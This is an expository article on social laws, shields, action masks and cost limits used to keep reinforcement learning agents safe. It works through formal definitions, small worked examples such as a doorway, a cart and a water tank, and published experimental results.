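# Shields, action masks and training constraints as social laws for reinforcement learners

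## Social laws, learning agents and three ways to restrict them

A social law is a rule that a designer sets before a group of agents starts to act. It forbids each agent certain actions in certain states so that the agents do not get in each other's way. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, programs that share a resource, or players in a simulated game. Traffic rules are a familiar example. A driver who keeps to the right gives up half of the road but does not have to negotiate with every oncoming car.

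The theory of social laws was developed in the early 1990s for agents that plan their actions and obey the rules. Many agents now learn by trial and error instead, and a written rule has no effect on a program that picks some actions at random. Engineers therefore build the restriction into the learning system. The three main devices are a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the system runs; an action mask, which removes actions from an agent's choices; and a cost limit, which constrains the behavior that training produces.

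### What a social law forbids, and when it is useful

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, start from a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could in principle write the code for all the robots and foresee every interaction, but nobody controls all of them, and each new robot would force a rewrite. If everyone instead programs freely and the robots resolve conflicts as they meet, a central arbiter may receive too many requests to handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without an arbiter or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz credit the idea to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. Their own contribution was a formal model, first presented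 in a preliminary report, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992).

In the model, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one for each action. A law also helps an agent predict the results of its actions. A driver who knows nothing about the other cars can predict only that a left turn at an intersection will end in a completed turn or a crash, but given the traffic rules, the driver can rule out a crash. In the model, the set of possible next states therefore depends on the current state, the action and the law in force, and a stricter law never enlarges that set.

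A law must do more than keep agents safe, since forbidding all motion would prevent every collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz let the designer mark some states as focal, meaning that an agent may need to move between them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, each agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever legal actions the other agents take. A stricter law makes the effects of an agent's actions more certain but leaves it fewer actions to plan with.

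Their traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid show how much the choice of law can matter. If the robots cannot sense each other, one law sends them all along a single winding route through every cell. They never collide, and each can reach any goal in a number of steps proportional to n², but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid to reach an adjacent cell. Robots that can detect a neighbor one cell away can follow a better law, with one-way lanes on a coarser grid laid over the first, first-come priority at junctions, and a prescribed path inside each block. A journey that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes about t + 2n, if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long. Each robot still chooses its own destinations and their order.

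Designers need to find a law only once, which is the main reason to fix it in advance, but finding it can take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete in the number of an agent's states, so no known method for finding a useful law stays fast as that number grows. It becomes tractable under extra conditions, for example when the agent's state splits into a few small components and only a handful of laws applies to each. Some useful laws forbid more than they need to. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) prefer the useful law with the fewest constraints, because it leaves an agent the most room to adjust when its abilities or goals change. Later work uses the term permissiveness for how many actions a restriction leaves open.

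Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law. They list as open questions how a few disobedient agents would affect the society and whether agents could arrive at a law by trial and error. *Stable Social Laws* (Tennenholtz, 1998) notes that when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards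 count. The agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards at the start, so it has to estimate them, directly or indirectly, from what happens when it acts.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions Aⁱ and a reward function Rⁱ for each agent i, a transition function, and a discount factor. At each step all agents choose at once, and their joint action (a¹, …, aⁿ) determines the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such a game as a collection of payoff tables, one for each state, with a cell for every joint action. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social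 Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, treat a social law as a transformation that turns a Markov game into the same game with restrictions on the agents.

Learners in a Markov game are hard to keep safe because danger usually lies in the combination of their actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of two agents in a row of cells, each able to move left, move right or stay. Each earns 10 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for a collision. If the agents are side by side and one moves toward the other, they collide if the other stays put but not if it moves away. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that an agent typically does not know the others' policies. It must learn them or treat the other agents as noise in the environment. Whether a move is penalized therefore depends on what the other agents do, and the odds of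 a penalty change as they learn. The agents also have to collide to discover the penalty.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often agents collide when they move at random on small grids, roughly as a learner does before it has learned anything. Two agents on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles collided in 72.7% of runs, and three agents on a 3-by-3 grid in 98.6%. These grids are very crowded, so the rates mean little for a roomy warehouse. Their training results are more informative. They trained agents by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Collisions became rarer as training went on, and fell faster when the reward included a penalty for them, but they occurred during training with and without the penalty. On a poster about similar grid tasks,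 Melcer (2024) reports thousands of collisions during unshielded training and none with a shield.

### Shield, action mask and cost limit

A shield is a component, computed from a model and a safety rule, that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training and use. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one by treating safety as a game against the environment. They compute the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in that region. It therefore has to intervene well before anything has gone wrong. For example, it must make a car heading for a cliff brake while braking still helps. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct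 an unsafe choice afterwards. Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. For several agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues place one central shield between the agents and the environment. It checks the joint action and, if that is unsafe, substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

An action mask is the list of actions that an agent may choose from at the current step. It is a form in which a restriction can reach a learner, and a shield is one source of masks. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, computes a shield and passes it to the learner as a mask, with one true-or-false entry for each action. Another source is a simple feasibility rule, such as that a machine cannot start a job whose parts have not arrived. *Novel Multi-Agent Action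 Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) instead separates masks from shields by timing, with a mask filtering the choices beforehand and a shield monitoring the choice and correcting it. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a shield can be applied as a mask.

With a cost limit, the designer adds a second signal, the cost, which registers harmful events, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a threshold d. No single action is forbidden, and because the limit applies to the expected cost, individual runs can exceed it. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with d = 0.5, in which the best policy that meets the limit chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but one of the paths it can follow costs more than that.

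| | Shield over joint actions | Action mask for each agent | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the system runs, in training and in use, before or after the agents choose | While the system runs, before each agent chooses | In training, through the updates to the policy |
| How it binds | At every step | At every step | On average over many runs |
| Who must know the joint action | The shield, before the action takes effect | Nobody at run time; whoever writes the lists must check the combinations beforehand | Nobody at run time; in training, the cost signal must register harmful combinations |
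| What model it needs | A safety rule and a cautious model of the environment | Enough to write the lists: a feasibility rule, or everything a shield needs | None, but a cost signal and trials in which costs occur |

The model that a shield needs can be coarse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough for a team of rescue robots, since the shield only has to prevent violations and can leave the finer dynamics to learning. But the guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the real environment can do. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that shields in theory prevent all violations, but depend on a dynamics model, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. It proposes using a shield early in training and lifting it as the policy learns to respect a cost limit, after which only the bound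 on the average cost remains.

Of the four points in the table, knowledge of the joint action causes the most trouble when there are several agents. A central shield needs the full state and every agent's chosen action in time to change that action. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) object that this requires strong assumptions about communication and observation, which a fleet of robots with weak radio links may not meet. Separate masks avoid the problem at run time because each agent reads only its own list, but they have a drawback that appears even in the smallest possible case.

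### Two agents and one unsafe pair

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. One can read 1 as entering a narrow doorway and 0 as waiting. If both agents choose at random, they collide a quarter of the time, and the chance of at least one collision in ten independent rounds is about 94%.

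A central shield can allow all three safe pairs, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), but only if it sees both choices before they take effect. This is because whether one agent can safely choose 1 depends on the other's choice. When both choose 1, the shield changes one choice to 0.

Suppose instead that each agent gets a mask, and that the designer permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent may choose 1, because the other might choose 1 too. Each mask then permits only 0, so the only joint action left is (0,0) and neither agent ever goes through the door. If the team earns its reward from (1,0), the masks have removed the best safe outcome along with the unsafe one.

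A social law can do better by treating the agents differently. It requires agent 2 to choose 0 and leaves agent 1 free, which allows both (0,0) and (1,0). Adalat and colleagues describe this as a promise by agent 2 that agent 1's mask can rely on. The law does better only because it assumes obedience, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did. Agent 1 may walk into the doorway at any time, and its safety then depends entirely on agent 2, whereas under the cautious masks either agent can prevent a collision by keeping to its own list, even if the other misbehaves.

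No pair of lists can allow all three safe pairs and still rule out the unsafe pair (1,1). If both lists include 1, the agents can play (1,1), but removing 1 from either list also rules out a safe pair. In the payoff table, taking an action off one agent's list deletes a whole row or column, so it cannot remove only the unsafe cell.

Adalat and colleagues call a set of joint actions a rectangle if it has the form R¹ × … × Rⁿ, where each agent i has its own non-empty list Rⁱ and every combination is allowed. A law or mask that gives each agent its own list always allows a rectangle, and it is safe only if every joint action in that rectangle is safe. For two agents, the set of safe joint actions is itself a rectangle exactly when, for any two members (a, b) and (a′, b′), it also contains (a, b′) and (a′, b). Separate lists can then allow every safe joint action. In the doorway case, (1,0) and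 (0,1) are both safe, but swapping the second agent's choices produces (1,1), which is unsafe, so the safe set is not a rectangle.

The share of safe joint actions that the best rectangle excludes depends on the danger. With ten agents at the doorway and room for one, there are eleven safe joint actions: nobody enters, or exactly one agent does. If two agents' lists both included entering, both could enter at once, so at most one agent can be free to enter, and the best rectangle contains only two of the eleven. If ten machines share an electrical circuit that trips only when all ten run at once, there are 1,023 safe joint actions. A law that keeps a single machine off allows 512 of them, while masks that must be safe whatever the other machines do allow only one, with every machine off.

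Cautious masks do even worse when two robots meet on a path. The robots pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but neither action is safe against every choice by the other robot, so the masks would be empty. Yang and Yoshida find the same problem with two agents that cannot see each other, where neither has an action that is safe whatever the other does. The robots have two rectangles available, each with a single joint action, and the law has to pick one in advance. It hardly matters which, as long as both robots have the same one.

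In the doorway case, it does matter which agent the law binds. If (1,0) is rewarded, the law that binds agent 2 loses no reward, and the mirror-image law, which binds agent 1, is useless because it rules out (1,0). The designer has to choose between them before the agents have learned what the rewards are. A law can also vary with the state. If the state includes a clock, agent 1 may enter at even steps and agent 2 at odd ones. The permitted set is still a rectangle at each step, but taking turns slows the agents down. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered such time slices for their grid and rejected them, partly because they could multiply a robot's journey time by the number of robots.

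A positive cost limit can leave every joint action possible, including unsafe ones. Let the pair (1,1) cost 1 and set the limit at 0.1 per round. If the two agents choose independently and each plays 1 with probability 0.3, the expected cost is 0.09, which is within the limit, and the unsafe pair occurs about once in eleven rounds. With a limit of zero, independent agents can use only policies in which at least one of them never plays 1. Agents that randomize independently can produce any combination of the actions they each use, so the joint actions they can reach always form a rectangle. To mix (1,0) and (0,1) in the same state without ever producing (1,1), they would need a shared signal or a component that sees both choices.

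A rectangle can be safe but still fail the old test of usefulness. In the 4-by-4 grid with two agents, Yang and Yoshida compared two shields that gave each agent its own list of allowed actions. The agents chose at random from their lists. Neither shield allowed a collision. Both agents reached their targets in 27.3% of runs with no shield, 5.1% with the cautious shield, which often made them stand still, and 92.9% with the more permissive one.

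## Shields for a single learner (2015 onward)

When only one agent learns, the safety of its actions does not depend on what another learner does at the same moment. The remaining difficulty is acting early enough, as with the car that has to brake well before the cliff. Engineers first met this problem in electronic circuits, and they designed the earliest shields for them.

### From circuits to learners

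*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses hardware designs that are too complex to verify or whose supplier does not disclose the source code. Model checking, which proves that a finished design meets its specification, may not cope with a large design. Reactive synthesis, which generates a correct design automatically, needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design is to build. The paper proposes leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small component, called a shield, to its output. The shield changes an output only when one of a few critical rules would otherwise be broken, and it changes as little as possible.

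Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with car sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing that depends on the weather, but only three rules are critical. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield for the first two rules needs only a table of permitted outputs. The third concerns the order of events, so the shield also has to remember which road, if any, had green at the previous step.

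Bloem and colleagues inserted two faults in such a controller. One switched green directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at a rare moment, and the other kept the farm road green when an emergency vehicle came. In their test run, the shield turned both roads red at each fault and left every other output unchanged.

After a correction, this kind of shield cannot determine which permitted output a working controller would have given, so it tracks every possibility until later outputs rule some out. This bookkeeping can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. One test used nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data line. Computing the shield took 0.1 seconds for the smallest sets and 242 seconds for a larger one, and did not finish within an hour for three others.

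The method also assumes that violations are rare, but a learner that explores at random breaks rules often. If a second violation comes while the shield is still recovering from the first, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed for learners two years later avoids the guesswork by following the action that takes effect. But it needs a model of the environment, because most rules for a learner concern what its actions do to the world. The traffic light shield needs no such model because its rules concern the controller's own outputs.

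### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a 100-liter hot-water tank. A learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heating bill low, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". Half of the wear rule becomes G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), meaning that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps. The method accepts only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" is a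 safety rule, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because a tank that has not yet been full might still fill later.

A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state in response to what happens at each step. Its state records the history needed to check the formula, including how long ago the valve last changed. A violation sends it to an error state.

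The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment. For the tank, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out. The model gives ranges without probabilities, and it leaves out the heating, which is irrelevant to the rule. The program then combines the automaton and the model into a product, in which each state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The tank's product has 602 states.

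The program solves a safety game on this product between two players. One sets the valve, and the other, the environment, picks any inflow and outflow that the model allows. The first player loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, a winning strategy works whatever flows it picks.

The program finds the winning region by repeated deletion. It starts with W₀, the set of all safe states, and computes

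Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action leads from s only to states in Wₖ, whatever the opponent does}

until a round deletes nothing. A state that drops out in round k is one from which the opponent can force a violation within k steps. In every state that survives, some action is certain to lead to another survivor, so the first player can go on choosing such actions indefinitely. Koenighofer et al. note that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The graph itself is the obstacle. As Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out, the cost of computing a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state.

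The finished shield for the tank does not let the learner open the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate add 6 liters and the level must stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds and the tank may lose 3 liters in that time.

### A cart near the end of its track

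A smaller example that we can solve by hand is a cart with a position x and a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. At each step the cart changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, within that range, and then moves forward by its new speed. Positions of 5 or more are unsafe, which leaves fifteen safe states.

The first round of deletion removes only (4,2), where braking lowers the speed to 1 and takes the cart to 5, and coasting takes it to 6. The second round removes nothing. From (3,2), for example, the cart can brake to (4,1) and then to (4,0), where it stands still. The winning region therefore has fourteen states.

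If the cart coasts at (2,2), it moves to (4,2). Position 4 is safe, so a filter that checked only the next position would allow the move, but every action from (4,2) leads off the safe track. The shield therefore has to block coasting at (2,2), where the cart can still brake safely to (3,1). It blocks speeding up at (2,1) for the same reason. The table gives the speed changes that the shield permits in each state.

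| Speed | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 | lost |

A faster cart needs more rounds. If the top speed is 3, the first round deletes (4,2), (3,3) and (4,3). The second deletes (2,3), because even braking from there leads to (4,2).

So far the opponent has had no choices. It gets one if the top speed is 2 again and a gust of wind can push a moving cart one extra cell. Braking from (3,2) may now end at 5, so (3,2) is lost as well, and the shield has to block coasting at (1,2), which it used to permit. It blocks coasting there however rare the gusts are, because the game contains no probabilities. Later shields allow a small, calculated risk.

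### The most permissive shield

Many shields would protect the cart. One that permitted only braking and standing still would be safe too, but the cart would soon stop for good. Brorholt and colleagues define a shield as a rule that permits at least one action in each state and keeps every run that starts in a winning state safe. The most permissive shield permits the largest set of actions in every state. It is unique and equals the union of all shields, which permits an action wherever at least one shield does.

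The union is itself a shield, because any action it permits in a winning state is permitted there by at least one shield. Every run under that shield is safe, so the action can lead only to winning states, and a system that follows the union never leaves the winning region. The union is also the only shield that includes all the others, since two different shields cannot each include the other. The argument holds only for a single decision maker. With separate lists for two agents, as at the doorway, the union of two safe laws would let both agents enter.

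Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, permitting it would create a positive probability of a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. A more permissive shield therefore requires a looser rule or a more precise model. With evidence that the track has no gusts, for example, the shield would again allow coasting at (1,2).

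Control theorists had a similar idea earlier. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Koenighofer et al. place shields within this theory.

### Filtering before the choice and correcting after it

A shield that acts before the agent chooses an action works only if the learning algorithm accepts a list of permitted actions that changes from state to state. Koenighofer et al. point to versions of two common algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, that accept such a list.

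A shield that acts after the choice works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that won't be retrained. But it leaves open what the learner should conclude from a corrected step. Suppose the cart is at (2,2), the learner picks coasting, and the shield brakes instead, moving the cart to (3,1) and producing a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to handle this. If the learner credits the reward to coasting, then coasting at (2,2) looks as good as braking, and the final policy may well include it. If the learner records a penalty for coasting instead, it can learn to avoid coasting there without ever having left the track, although the final policy isn't guaranteed to be free of unsafe choices. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. Koenighofer et al. recommend a third way, crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

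Corrections can also slow learning, because the learner does not see the results of what it chose. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this slowdown by having the learner submit a ranking of several actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the learner can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

### What the guarantee covers

With a correct shield, every run obeys the rule during and after training, whichever learning algorithm is used and however poorly it has learned, and at least one action is always available. The guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the environment can do, the run starts in the winning region, and the shield stays active and receives correct information about the state. For example, Koenighofer et al. note that a shield can keep an aircraft out of any state marked as a collision, but cannot make sure that a vision system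 classifies an object correctly.

Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so in their game the controller wins any play in which the environment does something outside it. If a burst pipe let water into the tank faster than the model allows, the shield could detect that the model had failed, and from then on it would permit every action. Engineers therefore need a fallback for such cases, such as braking, landing, or permitting only the least dangerous action, as Koenighofer et al. suggest. There is separate research on shields built from inexact models.

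A safety rule also cannot require progress. The cart can stand at (0,0) forever without breaking any rule, so a shield can be safe and still fail Shoham and Tennenholtz's test of usefulness for social laws. Under some conditions, a shield can also help an agent reach its goal. Koenighofer et al. describe one that stops an aircraft from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. If the agent also keeps trying random actions, it will eventually get there.

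### Convergence and reward

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to the best policy when a single agent faces an environment whose rules do not change. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an environment and a fixed shield together form another environment of this kind, so the same algorithms converge with the shield in place. This requires the shield to replace actions by a rule that stays the same over time. The learner must also be able to see the shield's state, unless that follows from what it sees already. At a level of 50 liters, for example, the shield may or may not permit a change of the valve, depending on when the last one happened. A learner that sees only the water level would get different results from the same choice in the same situation. The cart's learner does not need to see the shield's state, because position and speed determine the permitted actions.

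This shows that learning converges, but not how good the resulting policy is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) answers that question for safety filters, which serve as shields in settings with continuous movement. An action is safe here if it is certain to keep the system in the largest region where it can stay safe forever. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every other action with a safe one. The paper proves that the best policy learned under a perfect filter, and used with it, earns as much as the best policy that never violates the rule. This holds because the filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the learner is choosing among exactly the safe policies. A policy within ε of the best under the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy.

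The theorem assumes bounded rewards, an environment that does not change over time, a start inside the safe region, and a perfect filter. It covers the result of training but not its speed. A shield computed from a cautious model is not a perfect filter, because it also blocks some actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, if the gusts never come, the cart that is forbidden to coast at (1,2) can lose reward no matter how long it trains.

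A strict safety rule can reduce a learner's reward even when a shield enforces it perfectly. Koenighofer et al. trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind sometimes blew it off course. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash made the drone fly all the way around a building, the only route that ruled out a crash, and this detour lowered its reward. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5% within 20 steps let it take a shorter route between buildings. Drones with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than those with the strict shield or with none.

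Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling inside a square wall, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and it allowed no violations. The other used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, and it allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Cars trained with the filters finished with returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the car with the simulating filter also learned considerably faster, probably because high speed near the wall makes random exploration wasteful. Both filters relied on learned approximations, so the experiments show that the approach can work with an imperfect filter but do not strictly test the theorem.

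### Early experiments and current tools

Alshiekh and colleagues ran small experiments. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this grid and 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards. In the larger grid, the robot learned the best path only when the shield worked with a ranking of three actions and gave no penalties. With a single action or with penalties, it settled on a worse path.

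In another task, a neural network steered a car around a block in a 480 by 480 pixel area. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shield for the water tank took less than a second to compute. Learners found the best policy with or without it, but sooner with it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. It prevented all violations without changing the score. These results showed that shields need not slow learning, but the experiments did not test what happens when the model is wrong. The models of the two grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image.

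For years, using a shield also required expertise in formal verification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and attaches them to learning programs through Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk. The library calculates the risk of each action in each state once, before training, and can then filter actions before the learner chooses one or replace them afterwards. If no action meets the limit, the filter permits the least risky ones. The program can therefore keep running in states outside the winning region, but the limit no longer holds there.

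The library comes with small grid worlds for which it writes the model automatically. In one, an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary patrols. Over five training runs, agents with a shield that allowed no risk quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while agents without a shield kept getting caught and earned little reward throughout. For other environments, the user has to write the model in a specialized language, along with a function that translates the learner's observations into states of the model.

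The size of the state space remains the main limit. Koenighofer et al. write that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states. TempestPy lists every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. Its developers plan to replace these lists with a more compact symbolic representation and to add automatic models for robotics and for environments with several agents.

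## Action masking and its effect on learning (2017 onward)

When a shield removes actions before the agent chooses, the learning algorithm has to learn from choices made from a changing list of actions. Programs that play computer games had the same problem, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Huang and Ontañón (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that a program that plays Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. For example, it cannot buy an item without enough gold. From 2017 on, papers on StarCraft II and Dota 2 reported that their programs masked out invalid actions, but they usually explained how in only a few sentences.

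### How a mask enters the update

A policy network usually computes a score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. With three actions and logits of 1, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. To forbid the second action, the program replaces its logit with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The sum is then 3.718, and the probabilities become 0.731, 0 and 0.269. The first action is still 2.7 times as likely as the third, so the mask removes one action without changing the relative probabilities of the others.

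Programmers often use a large negative number such as −10⁸ instead of minus infinity. This is harmless unless the mask forbids every action, as the cautious masks did for the two robots that met on a path. All the logits then have the same value, so the softmax function gives every forbidden action the same probability and the agent picks one at random. A designer who uses masks for safety therefore has to decide separately what the agent does when no action is allowed.

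The mask also changes what the learner learns from a step. A policy gradient algorithm raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose the learner took the first action and the return was 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the three logits is (0.755, −0.665, −0.090), so the update raises the first logit and lowers the other two. With the mask, the gradient is (0.269, 0, −0.269), so the logit of the forbidden second action does not change.

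Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a valid policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update therefore follows the true gradient of the masked policy's expected return. The proof assumes that the mask depends only on the state, and it does not show that the same network would do well without a mask. If several agents learn at once, the result holds for each agent against the others' current policies, which keep changing.

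Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this maximum should include only the actions that the mask allows in s′. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the estimates in the next state are 5 for a forbidden action and 2 and 1 for two allowed ones. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, but a learner that leaves the mask out of the maximum computes 5.5. The estimate of 5 may be only an initial guess. A learner that keeps its estimates in a table never corrects it, because it never tries the action, and the error spreads to every state that leads there.

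### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

The main alternative to masking is to let the learner choose invalid actions and penalize it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on a task where a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Most of the difficulty lies in selecting a unit that can act. A random selection is valid one time in eight on a 4-by-4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24-by-24 map. The agents trained for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting.

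Agents with masks reached the full return of 40 on all four map sizes, and found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and only if they were small. With a penalty of 0.01, agents on that map also reached 40, but with a penalty of 1 they stopped selecting invalid units and earned nothing. On the larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1. On the 10-by-10 map, penalized agents needed between 1.6% and 3.4% of the training time to find their first reward. The experiment covers a single task, but the gap is too wide to come from chance differences between runs.

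They also tested a common implementation mistake, sampling from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example with three logits, this would lower the second logit although the learner never tried that action. Agents trained this way received as much reward as correctly masked agents on the smaller maps, and more on the smallest. But their policies changed much more sharply from one update to the next, and on the largest map they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correctly masked agents.

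*VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, ends a run with a fixed penalty whenever the learner chooses an action outside the mask. In theory, as the penalty grows to infinity, the best policy gives such actions zero probability, exactly as a hard mask would. This equivalence is little help in practice because it concerns the best policy, and the µRTS agents with the largest penalty were among the least likely to find it.

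### Replacing or projecting an unsafe action

A shield that acts after the learner chooses must substitute another action for an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, which uses a random safe action or a fixed fallback, from projection, which uses the safe action closest to the learner's choice. Projection is common for continuous actions such as setting thrust or steering angle. For these actions, they propose a simple mask that shrinks the whole range of actions onto the safe range.

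Suppose a learner can set a control anywhere from −10 to 10, but only values from −4 to 4 are safe, and the learner chooses 7. The table shows how each method handles this choice.

| Method | Action carried out | Action stored for learning | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that shrinks the range | 2.8 | 7 | The result of 2.8, which it always gets when it chooses 7 in this state |
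| Replacement | A random value from −4 to 4, or a fallback such as 0 | 7, the substitute, or both | The result of the substitute, plus any penalty for the correction |
| Projection | 4 | 7, 4, or both | The result of 4, which is the same for every choice above 4, plus any penalty |
| Penalty only | 7 | 7 | The real result of 7, including any damage, minus the penalty |

With a mask over a list of separate actions, the action chosen and the action carried out are the same, so there is only one action to store. With the other methods, which action to store depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms, including proximal policy optimization, assume that their data come from the current policy, so storing the substitute gives them an action that the policy may almost never choose. Deep Q-learning can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose.

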